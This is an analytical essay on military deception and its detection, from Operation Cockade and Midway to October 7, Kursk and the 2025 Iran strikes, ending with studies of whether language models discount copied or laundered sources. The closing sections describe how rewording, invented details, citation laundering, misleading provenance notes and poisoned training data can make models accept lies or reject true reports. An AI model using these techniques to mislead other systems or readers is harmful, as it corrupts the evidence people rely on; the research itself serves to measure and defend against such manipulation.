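Bacon blames an implausible story and a lack of resources. The story was weak, and Allied army planners had called Wadham "a very weak plan" before it began. The shortage of bombers is a less convincing explanation. The Americans flew 1,841 bomber sorties, about two-thirds of the number in the original plan, and the missing third probably would not have changed German minds. German leaders did not expect an invasion of western Europe that year. Double agents and radio operators could supply signs of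 one with few resources, but the signs that might have overcome this disbelief, such as battleships close to the French coast, would have required forces the Allies needed for the real war.

Cockade also required more of the Germans than Fortitude did. In June 1944 the deceivers wanted the Fifteenth Army to stay where it was, which an unsure German general could do while he waited for better information. In September 1943 they wanted German aircraft to come out and fight, so the plan failed if an unsure general waited.

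The deception convinced one important German, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the commander in the west. He expected a landing at Boulogne and was angry with the high command for taking ten divisions from him, but others decided where the divisions went.

Cockade's failure did not expose the deceivers, however. The Germans went on trusting the double agents, and according to Bacon they also accepted that the Allies had 51 divisions in Britain when there were only 17. Masterman thought the false order of battle made little progress until the following winter, so the Germans may have reached part of that total on their own. Either way, a year later the exaggerated count made Fortitude's imaginary army group easier to believe, though this was not the advantage Cockade's planners had wanted. Daniel and colleagues concluded that deceptions almost always bring the deceiver some advantage.

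### Can experience protect a target?

Cockade failed to fool the Germans because its story happened to conflict with what they already believed, not because they had a method for detecting deception. Judging reports by existing beliefs leads to rejecting the truth when those beliefs are wrong. Heuer reports that Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans had reached the enemy before an attack, five of them planted and five genuinely leaked. The victims believed all five plants and rejected four of the five genuine plans, which is worse than chance.

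Practice at deceiving others does not seem to help much in detecting deception. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, however skilled their victims were at deception themselves. The British, for example, kept expecting a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it, because of what Whaley calls a "flimsy campaign". He thought general advice to stay alert was useless without a procedure to follow.

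In April 1972, Davis and Grabo told military planners in *Deception* that the average analyst was "almost totally unprepared" to deal with an enemy's deception. Both worked at the National Indications Center, which watched for signs of an attack on the United States or its allies. They noted that the Pentagon library's card catalogue had no entry under "Warning" or "Deception". Grabo later wrote that the most experienced analysts could sometimes be "as vulnerable as the novice" (quoted in Bruce 2020).

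### Looking for what does not fit

Whaley and a colleague, Jeffrey Busby, later studied 46 kinds of detective, meaning people whose work involves uncovering what others have hidden or faked. The central idea was to look for incongruities. An imitation always differs somewhere from the real thing, so it should have a feature that does not belong or lack one that does. The detective notices the odd detail, thinks of an explanation, works out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and checks. UN inspectors did this in Iraq when they asked why hospitals would buy growth media in drums of up to 100 kilograms.

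Missing features are harder to notice. In an experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists showed some people a full diagram of everything that might go wrong with a complex system, and showed others a version with parts left out. Even experts in the field failed to allow properly for what was missing. Heuer therefore advised analysts to ask what they would expect to see if the enemy were planning a particular operation, how likely they would be to see it, and what to conclude if they had not.

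Whaley suggested another use for incongruities. When analysts spot a dummy tank, they normally just remove it from their count of real tanks. He proposed plotting all known dummies on a separate map, because the pattern might show what the enemy wanted people to believe. Before Bagration, for example, German agents reported some of the Soviet mock-ups. Mapping these might have suggested where the Soviets wanted to draw attention, although it could not have located the missing tank army.

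The evidence for the method comes mainly from people who are good at it, and it does not show how often they raise false alarms. Honest reports contain oddities too. Suppose an analyst would find an oddity in 90% of false stories and 30% of true ones. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of deception. If he first thought the story had a 10% chance of being false, he should raise that to 25%. That would justify a further check, but it would be a poor reason to reject the story.

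People also explain incongruities away, as American analysts did with the wall across the path of Curveball's trailers. Heuer warned of the opposite danger too. Deception is a satisfying explanation for puzzling events because it is orderly, and an analyst who assumes it can make almost any evidence fit. In November 1977, for example, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's genuine offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack.

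A deceiver who can read the target's messages, as the British did through Ultra, may learn which details have aroused suspicion and repair them. He can also plant incongruities deliberately. Whaley cites the Allied offensive in August 1944 against the Gothic Line, a German defensive position in Italy. Field Marshal Alexander had already deceived the Germans but then needed them to believe the opposite, so he deliberately revealed the first deception. A target who infers the enemy's real plan from every deception he uncovers is easy to mislead this way.

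### Tracing each report to its origin

An analyst can also examine how the reports reached him rather than what they say. He traces each one back to the person or instrument that first observed the event, then counts reports with the same origin as a single report.

Several targets could have benefited from this. Foreign Armies West could have discovered that "Josephine" in Stockholm was repeating the Abwehr's own documents. Davis and Grabo describe how the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises in eastern Europe in 1968 to cover its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts reported the exercises as real. Even after the invasion, some official reviews described the scenarios that the troops had supposedly practised, using information that came entirely from the Soviet press. The analysts quickly believed the announcements because every earlier one had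 been true.

All of these examples come from failures, and it is easy to say in hindsight which report somebody should have traced. Analysts often cannot trace a report to its origin because a foreign service will not identify its informant, as happened with one of the four sources on Iraq's mobile laboratories.

Tracing may also come too late to undo a report's influence. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters randomly told some participants that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly. Afterwards they explained that the feedback had been false, but the participants still tended to judge their ability by it. Heuer inferred that a double agent's reports could keep influencing a service after it learned that the enemy controlled him. It would therefore be safer to check a report's origin before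 building an assessment on it. If the report is discredited later, analysts need to redo the assessment without it, since a warning in the file may not be enough.

A well-prepared deceiver can fake the origins of reports. Garbo's 27 sub-agents supposedly lived in different places, and a German officer who traced their reports would have found 27 apparent origins. To discover the deception, he would have had to notice that nobody except Garbo had ever met them. Some controlled channels do have separate origins. FUSAG's radio traffic came from real transmitters and Brutus's reports came from a real Polish officer, and no record available to the Germans would have connected the two. Tracing can reveal that one report is a copy of another, but the same person may still control the sources of two original reports.

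### Comparing rival explanations

Heuer's remedy was to make analysts consider several explanations at once. He observed that people usually ask whether a piece of evidence supports the explanation they already favour, and overlook that it may support the others equally well. His advice grew into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, including deception, and all the important evidence in a grid, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help him choose between them, however impressive they look. He tries to eliminate explanations, and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, he checks how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong, and notes what future events would change his mind.

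A small grid for the Germans in June 1944 might have looked like this.

| Evidence | If a second landing was coming | If the army group in Kent was mostly a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report the army group | Expected | Expected |
| Radio traffic agrees with the agents | Expected | Expected |
| Prisoners confirm that the agents were right about other divisions | Expected | Expected |
| Garbo transmits for two hours without interference | Surprising | Expected |

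The first three items persuaded the Germans, but only the last one strongly favours one explanation over the other. The right grid is easy to draw up eighty years later. A German analyst would have had to think of the second explanation and take it seriously, and Heuer noted that people are poor at listing all the possibilities.

Controlled tests of the procedure have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it in 2008 on professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. It reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief, but only among those without that experience. In an experiment reported in 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the procedure or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. It may also have made their judgements less consistent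 and less accurate. Neither experiment included an opponent who controlled several of the participants' sources, so the procedure might do better or worse at exposing deception than it did in these tests.

There is some reason to fear that the grid would do worse. An analyst who counts the items against each explanation will count five reports from one controller as five separate items, unless he has first traced them to their source. A deceiver who knew the procedure could also supply several items that contradict the true explanation. The grid is probably most useful for showing which evidence would settle the question, so that someone can look for it.

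### The water shortage at Midway

Sometimes the target can create that evidence himself. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's main naval code. The messages pointed to a large attack on a place the Japanese called AF. The codebreakers thought AF was Midway, a small American base north-west of Hawaii, but officers in Washington were not convinced.

The codebreakers arranged a test. The Americans used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not tap, to tell the base to send a radio message in plain English saying that its water-distilling plant had broken down. A Japanese listening post picked up the message, and the Americans soon decoded a Japanese report that AF was short of fresh water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had his aircraft carriers waiting near Midway when the Japanese arrived in early June, and the Americans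 sank four Japanese carriers.

The test was powerful because the expected report would have been very unlikely if AF were anywhere but Midway. Suppose the Japanese had an even chance of hearing the message and reporting it in a code the Americans could read, and that if AF were somewhere else, there was one chance in a thousand that it would run short of water that week. The report would have a likelihood ratio of 500, making it stronger evidence than four independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Silence would have been much weaker evidence against Midway, with a ratio of about one half, because the Japanese might have missed the message.

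Midway is another famous success, but nobody has counted the similar tests that produced no answer or a misleading one. Whaley thought the Japanese deception at Midway was "primitive" and Japanese security poor. In 1969, Midway was the closest case he knew of to a victim discovering a deception plan in advance.

Tests of this kind are harder to use on a double agent. An agent's employers usually check him by asking a question they already know the answer to. If the enemy controlling him knows the answer too, it can let him give it, which makes him look more reliable. Sending a second agent to check on the first does not help if the enemy catches him as well, as the British did with the Abwehr's agents in 1940. A good test needs an answer that the deceiver does not know, cannot give without too much harm to his own side, or does not realise anyone is waiting for.

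The Midway test met the last of these conditions, because the Japanese did not know the Americans were reading their code. It established only what AF meant, and the Americans still had to trust that the messages about an attack on AF were genuine. If the Japanese had known about the codebreaking, they could have repeated the story about the water and used the same code to announce an attack they did not intend to make. The Americans would then have had more confidence in a channel that Japan controlled.

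## Have satellites, drones and machine analysis made such deception harder?

In June 1944 the Soviet 5th Guards Tank Army moved to Belorussia, and German intelligence did not find it there before the offensive began. Today such an army would have to hide from commercial satellites, small drones, civilians who post pictures online, and software that compares what they record. Some soldiers and analysts have concluded that large deceptions are now almost impossible. Others expect such software to help deceivers more than their targets.

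### Two predictions

The belief in a transparent battlefield, where nothing can hide, is older than the drones. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, recall that Admiral Bill Owens predicted at the turn of the century that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for this view. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) quotes General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who blamed "absolute transparency" for a deadly zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front. Boyer and Becker (2024), in *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk*, an analysis for the U.S. Army, explain that cheap drones watch the front almost constantly, so neither side can gather enough troops for a large attack and the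 fighting has become static.

Geist and Blumenthal, researchers at the RAND Corporation, thought AI might help those who hide more than those who search. A deceiver has complete data on his own forces and can use it to train software that imitates how they appear to a camera, a radar or a radio receiver. The searcher has to train his software on whatever he has collected about the enemy, which is incomplete and may include fakes. In the method they describe for the deceiver, one program generates fakes and another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other's results. The deceiver can also add the typical flaws of a fake to his genuine radio traffic, so that a program looking for those flaws will reject real messages too. Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate false signals, decoys and real equipment to confuse the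 enemy.

They also doubted the fusion software, which must work out which of many faint detections come from the same moving object and then estimate where each object is. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so programs use approximations that are sometimes wrong, and a deceiver could exploit the errors. In 2019 such systems worked fairly well with little noise but much worse with a lot. These systems have had seven years to improve, but part of the argument does not depend on how good they are. Any fusion method rests on assumptions, and a false one can mislead even a superintelligent program. For example, a program that treats camera, radar and radio as independent sources will be far too confident if one planner arranged what all three detected.

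Geist and Blumenthal based their argument on what the technology might do and had no battlefield results. Their argument is strongest for radio traffic and online posts, which software can produce directly. It is weaker for satellites, because a computer-generated picture of a tank has no effect on an enemy who takes his own pictures. Somebody still has to put an object of the right shape and temperature in the right field. AI may therefore make a consistent story much easier to write but not much easier to stage.

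### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli planners had expected a ground attack to come through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60, according to DW. Gaza is small and Israel watched it closely, so conditions there should have favoured modern sensors.

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* and *'Jericho Wall'* describe the Israeli military's own inquiries. These found failures of collection, where a service never obtains the information it needs, and failures of interpretation, where it has the information but draws the wrong conclusion.

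| | What Israel had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion plan | An outline in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022 | The knowledge that Hamas had come close to using it at least twice |
| Hamas's forces | Signs of stronger rocket units and of engineers able to breach the barrier | Surveillance of junior commanders and ordinary fighters |
| The final hours | Newly activated SIM cards and suspicious movements by rocket units | Any detection of the briefings, which reached thousands of people overnight |

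Israel called the invasion plan "Jericho Wall". Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described a force Hamas hoped to build one day. Only two or three junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Some officers who read it in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he learned of the plan only after the war had begun.

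Hamas controlled what it said in public and what happened on its side of the fence. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports from the military's inquiry that Hamas told everyone it wanted a ceasefire while it prepared to attack. In the last month it revived protests along the border, which investigators later decided had been cover for placing explosives. For the final 24 hours the border was completely quiet, and an intelligence officer on duty had nothing to put in his daily report. The sudden calm reassured analysts, though they could have treated it as suspicious, as the Finns did when Soviet radios fell silent in 1944.

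According to a summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the Israeli military already assumed that Hamas did not want a large war, and the deception "reinforced this perception". Hamas was not especially secretive, and had even produced a television series with scenes that closely resembled the later attack.

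### Five warnings in one night

At least five warning signs reached Israeli officers during the evening and night before the attack. One was the activation of 45 SIM cards in Gaza. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, wrote that this, along with other signs, might point to an attack. But its staff dismissed the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before.

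That comparison may have misled them. Ynetnews reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and then postponed. If so, the earlier activation, which the analysts were using as their example of normal behaviour, could have been part of the preparations for a real attack. This is only a possibility, since the report on Jericho Wall dates Hamas's near-attacks to the spring.

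Officers also had an innocent explanation for all the signs. Leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so Hamas had reason to be nervous. Suppose each of the five signs was twice as likely on the eve of an attack as on any other night, and that before they appeared the chance of an attack was one in a thousand. If the signs were independent, they would raise that chance to about 3%. If nervousness would have produced all five together, they were little more evidence than one sign, and the chance was about 0.2%.

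Neither figure would have justified a forecast of war. But if missing an invasion is a thousand times as bad as putting troops on alert for nothing, an alert makes sense at any probability above 0.1%. The officers did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died in the fighting. They held back partly because Hamas watched Israeli troop movements, and a sudden alert might have revealed that Israel had detected its activity. The inquiry concluded that the army could have prepared better without exposing its sources.

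No single authority saw all the warnings, either. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the air force passed what it had noticed to military intelligence, which did not share its own suspicions in return. Nobody briefed the head of the air force. The inquiry thought an alert would have been likely if one authority had seen everything. This is the usual argument for fusion, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and someone who saw everything might still have accepted the same innocent explanation.

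Israel had tried some of the standard remedies, including "red teams" set up in the weeks before the attack to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September the teams largely agreed with the existing view that Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, was pragmatic and did not want escalation. Ynetnews also relays a report by the journalist Ronen Bergman that the general in charge of the southern front fell for deception tactics he had warned about.

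Israel knew enough about the plan to defend the border against it but had only weak evidence of the date, so two inquiries that seem to disagree about whether it lacked information can both be right. The investigators of the final night wrote that the army had been "deaf and blind". Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had concentrated for years on Hamas's leaders and provided no locations for the attackers' phones and radios, even while thousands of them were operating inside Israel. A later committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman found that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, according to Israel National News.

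Some officers also expected too much of machines. Israel National News reports that Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, was shocked to find that serious people in intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace experts in Arabic. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, lists trusting technology over cultural understanding among the errors Israel repeated from 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. Almost all of this evidence comes from the army's own investigations. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the October 7 attack.

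### Signatures and decoys in Ukraine

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, examines how deception has worked in Ukraine. It describes a contest over signatures, the traces by which a sensor can recognise something. A column of vehicles produces dust, noise, heat and exhaust fumes, and the number of radios around a headquarters reveals its location. Analysts even use a free NASA fire-detection service to estimate how heavily each side is shelling. To hide a large force, a commander has to suppress all its signatures at once, as the argument for fusion would predict.

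A deceiver can also imitate the sounds of real forces. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of robotic vehicles then attacked where the Russians did not expect them, and took a section of trench without any soldiers crossing the line. The robots were new, but the Soviets had played recordings of tank engines through loudspeakers in 1944.

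Russia launches dozens of decoy drones at Ukraine almost every night to overload its air defences. The decoys work even though the Ukrainians know about them. Suppose a city has 20 interceptor missiles that never miss. It could shoot down ten armed drones, but if 30 decoys came with them and the defenders couldn't tell which were which, the missiles would destroy only five of the armed drones on average. The defenders believe nothing false, but they don't know which drones are armed. A sensor that could distinguish them would defeat the decoys, so this form of deception does depend on who has the better technology.

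Ryan and Singer also tested the classic maxims of deception, which the CIA collected in 1981, against the war, and they give examples for three. Ukraine exploited Russian preconceptions before its attack on Kursk, Russia's decoys exploit limits on how much people can process, and Ukraine varies its long-range strikes to achieve several kinds of surprise. The examples show that the maxims still describe what deceivers do, but Ryan and Singer did not count how often deceptions fail. They also quote NATO's advice that using more channels makes a deception more credible, which is only half of Jones's lemma.

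Ryan and Singer expect surprise to become harder but remain possible. Even small armed groups can now buy satellite pictures and other data that only rich states used to have. Ukraine's forces use a system called Delta, recently improved with machine learning, to share a common picture of the battlefield at every level of command. But Ryan and Singer consider "battlefield transparency" an overstatement, because true transparency would by definition make surprise impossible. Their argument refutes only the strongest version of the claim, since an army could see nearly every enemy tank and still be surprised by what the enemy does with them.

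### How Ukraine surprised Russia at Kursk

Something like this happened on 6 August 2024, when about 11,000 Ukrainian troops crossed from the Sumy region into Russia's Kursk region. They took almost 1,300 square kilometres in three weeks.

The Russians had some warning. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Kursk Incursion* (2025) says that the authorities reportedly knew of a build-up around Sumy, and Bury (2024), in *Putting Putin on the back foot*, mentions reports that Russian troops on the border had tried to raise the alarm. But Ukrainian soldiers had good reasons to be near Sumy. Russia had been threatening the region, and Ryan and Singer say the assault force was ostensibly there to defend it. Pro-Ukrainian forces had also made small raids across the border before. The Institute concluded, in a passage quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russian authorities failed to act on warnings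 before Ukrainian attack, documents show*, that an adversary may "observe force concentrations but not reliably discern an enemy's operational intent".

Ukraine kept its intentions secret by telling very few people. General Oleksandr Syrskyi planned the attack with a handful of senior officers, probably face to face, and many soldiers learned of it only hours beforehand. Syrskyi told Malzahn in an interview in *How Ukraine Took the Fight Into Russia* that his units stayed far from Sumy until ten days before the attack and hid in forests and ravines. Ukrainian drones shot down Russian reconnaissance drones, and jammers disrupted Russian communications. These measures kept information from the Russians without giving them false information.

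Ukraine also used active deception. Its leaders said publicly that they could not attack before the spring of 2025. The army announced that its 61st Mechanized Brigade was going to Vovchansk, on another part of the front, and Syrskyi says his forces simulated troop movements. When the 61st Brigade learned that it was going into Russia, some of its senior officers thought the incursion was the bluff.

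It is hard to say how much the false signals added. Secrecy is enough to explain why the Russians did not know the date. The public statements could help only if Russian commanders believed them. Syrskyi was also describing his own success and would not discuss the details during the war. Russia's weak defence had other causes. By his account, Russia had moved almost all of the 23,000 troops facing Sumy to the fighting near Kharkiv. Boyer and Becker think Russian leaders probably also relied on nuclear threats to keep Ukraine out. A better forecast might have changed little unless those leaders were willing to weaken their own offensives.

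Kursk is therefore a poor test of Zaluzhny's claim, because the Ukrainians avoided the areas with the most sensors. Boyer and Becker point out that this quiet sector had far fewer small drones than the active front, and that its conscript drone operators lacked training and experience.

### The bombers that flew to Guam

In the early hours of 21 June 2025, American B-2 stealth bombers took off from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites. Seven flew east for 18 hours with little communication, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. Others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. The Aviationist (2025) identified two groups of three, call signs MYTEE 11 and MYTEE 21, heading for Guam.

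Aviation enthusiasts soon noticed the decoys. They could not track the bombers directly, but they could listen to radio calls and follow the refuelling tankers on public websites. Another article in The Aviationist says the plan was designed to mislead such observers. The New York Times then reported the flight, citing the trackers' posts and air traffic communications, and Fortune (2025) repeated the Times. An observer quoted by The Aviationist said that defence officials had also confirmed it. A reader could thus have found a flight tracker, two publications and the government in agreement, but they were all describing a flight that the U.S. military controlled. Experts thought the bombers might be moving into position for a later attack, according to The Fiji Times' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out*.

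Cheap public sensors gave the deceiver another channel for misleading observers. An air force can choose which of its aircraft transmit on open frequencies, and flight trackers had no comparable view of the bombers that stayed quiet.

Some accurate clues were also public. EBU Spotlight's *Tracking the escalation* records that the tracking service Flightradar24 showed about 30 American military aircraft, mostly tankers, leaving for Europe on 16 June. The flights suggested that an operation might come from the east coast of America, but not when. President Trump meanwhile announced a two-week timeline, although the plan was already largely in place, according to a New York Times account relayed by The Daily Beast's *How Trump Almost Sabotaged His Own Secret Iran Strike*. His statement fitted the story that the bombers were only getting ready, whether or not he intended it to.

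The flight clearly misled journalists and experts, but it is much less certain that it misled Iran. In a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the westbound aircraft as a decoy to preserve surprise. Small Wars Journal goes further, saying the deception kept Iran "clueless" about the time and place. But both accounts are American and cite no Iranian records. Iran may have ignored the decoys and still failed to detect seven stealth aircraft, in which case secrecy preserved the surprise rather than the decoys.

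The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 (Olay, *Four Days In, Hegseth, Caine Say U.S. Making Decisive Progress in Iran*). This time the American military said it had begun with space and cyber operations against Iran's communications and sensor networks, which left the Iranians unable to see or coordinate. Doron Hadar, an Israeli reserve colonel who helped lead influence operations, said the usual aim was to persuade a rival that "the moment is not coming soon" (Michigan Public, 2026). An attacker who disables the sensors that could contradict his story has fewer signals to fake, and a target with many networked sensors may lose many of them at once.

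### Deceiving the software

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, plan to deceive an enemy's computers as well as its commanders. Deception was already central to their doctrine. Ryan and Singer note that the doctrine calls for feints, decoys and fake communications, and that commanders are expected to devise deception plans themselves, a task Western armies usually leave to staff officers. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) refers to the newer idea of deceiving computers as "counter-AI warfare".

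Singer and Graham describe three methods. Troops learn to change how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an AI system misidentifies it. They also learn to feed useless or poisoned data into the systems that supply an opponent's AI, and they practise swamping battlefield computers with noise.

Combining data from several sensors gives some protection against disguised vehicles, as long as the sensors' errors are independent. Poisoned data is more dangerous because it can remove that independence. If an opponent corrupts the data used to train the software to recognise a vehicle on camera, on radar and by its heat, all three checks may fail together. Noise works like Russia's decoy drones. It succeeds if the defender cannot pick out the real threat in time, even if it never fools the software.

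This evidence is about what Chinese troops are training to do, so it does not show how well it would work in a war. It does suggest that Chinese planners expect disguise and false data to be able to exploit weaknesses in automated analysis. They appear to worry about their own systems too, because Chinese leaders are drilling their teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

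## Do language models notice when many sources are really one?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read search results, news articles and messages from other programs and combine them into one answer. Like an intelligence analyst, a model may encounter several texts that agree only because they come from one author. In recent experiments, the best models discounted repeated evidence almost perfectly when the prompt said which reports shared a source. Fewer models did so when they had to trace the source themselves. Detecting liars who agree on a story without copying one another's words remains an unsolved problem.

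### Models that know which reports share a source

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested models on problems that have an exact answer. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives the starting probability of the fact, the source of each report and how strongly reports from the same source are correlated. This is enough to calculate what a perfect reasoner would conclude, so Shao and colleagues could measure each model's error on 2,976 problems.

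The table shows the weight that three agreeing reports from one source should get, measured in independent reports, and the average weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave them.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
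| 1 (copies) | 1 | 2.9 |

Haiku treated three copies almost like three independent reports. If a fact starts at even odds, three copies of one report should raise its probability to 65%, but the weight Haiku gave them would raise it to about 86%. Of two older models, Qwen2.5-32B gave three copies the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight, and in about half of its answers it repeated the starting probability.

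Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Shao and colleagues let these two models reason briefly before answering but switched reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, which may explain part of the gap.

Telling a model to count each source only once greatly improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. The instruction also worsened Opus's and Sol's answers in every case except exact copies, because they followed it and discarded evidence they had been weighing correctly. Shao and colleagues cite a similar side effect from *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao and colleagues of how models count restated evidence. In that study, statements about where documents came from could make models give less weight even to distinct documents, though this lowered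 the final odds by only about 4% to 11%.

### Copies and rewrites in the news

In real life, readers don't get a list of which reports share a source, and copying is common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that about 19% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they checked were news agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed material. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the archive and often lacked the other copy of an article.

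They then asked four models to judge 80 lies about invented people, so the models could not check the lies against their training. Each lie came with one or more reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how many of the lies each model accepted as true. In the "note" results, they also told the model that all the reports came from one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three different wordings | Three different wordings with note |
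|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, treated copies as confirmation with or without the note that they weren't. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four to discount exact copies well, since its rise from 64% to 76% could easily be chance. But it accepted every lie that came in three different wordings, although nothing in the prompt showed that three people had investigated separately.

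The note should have brought Gemini 2.5 Pro back to about 64%, its rate for a single report. Instead, the model rejected every lie and every true claim about an invented person. It seems to have treated the note as evidence that the story was false. An adversary who could attach such notes to true reports might therefore get a model to reject those reports.

Two of the models accepted fewer lies when the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets. The acceptance rate fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The identical text may have made the reports less believable, since three rival agencies would not normally publish the same words. Famous names made almost no difference when the wordings varied, so a liar could avoid this drop by rewording the reports.

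A program can also remove copies before a model sees them. One program that looked for shared runs of words found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Geist and Blumenthal expected AI to help those who hide more than those who search, and they were right about this kind of search. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in a report with those in an earlier report on the same subject. It flags the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new.

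The second test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, and it wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 also invented a few details to make its rewrites look like fresh reporting, the test caught 74% of them. It caught only 17% of the articles that human journalists had reworked from an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details of their own.

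Metales and colleagues found that even an imperfect filter for copies helped. They inserted claims into a collection of 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Without the filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the liar used copies, 14% when the liar used rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details.

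A fixed rule about the number of sources worked less well. In a simulation, a program that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let in 57% of the lies that a liar had spread through ten copies. The copy detector missed each copy 8% of the time, so the chance that at least one would look like a new source was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Sending more copies would raise that chance. Two liars who agreed on a false claim and wrote their own reports got past the rule every time, because there was no copy to detect. Britain's double agents and radio operators supported each other in the same way in 1944.

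### Citations that lead back to a guess

Web pages often cite the source of a claim, which lets readers trace it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models use these citations. In one example, several pages give 1204 as the founding year of Veramoor, a fictional place, but their citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A model fails if it presents the date as an established fact.

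Seven of the twelve models failed 29% to 96% of 100 such cases, with GPT-4o-mini the worst. Among the six worst models, 79% of the wrong answers explicitly cited agreement between several sources. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and three Claude models failed at most 5% of the time. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that rested on independent records, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

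But the five successful models might have reacted to the forum author's admission without following the citations. Jiao and colleagues checked this by writing every page in the same neutral style and changing only two citations. In one version all the pages depended on a single origin, and in the other on two independent ones. The table shows how often seven of the models called the claim established.

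| Model | One origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus clearly used the citations. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the first test because the original source admitted to guessing, which made it sound unreliable. A competent deceiver would not plant a source like that.

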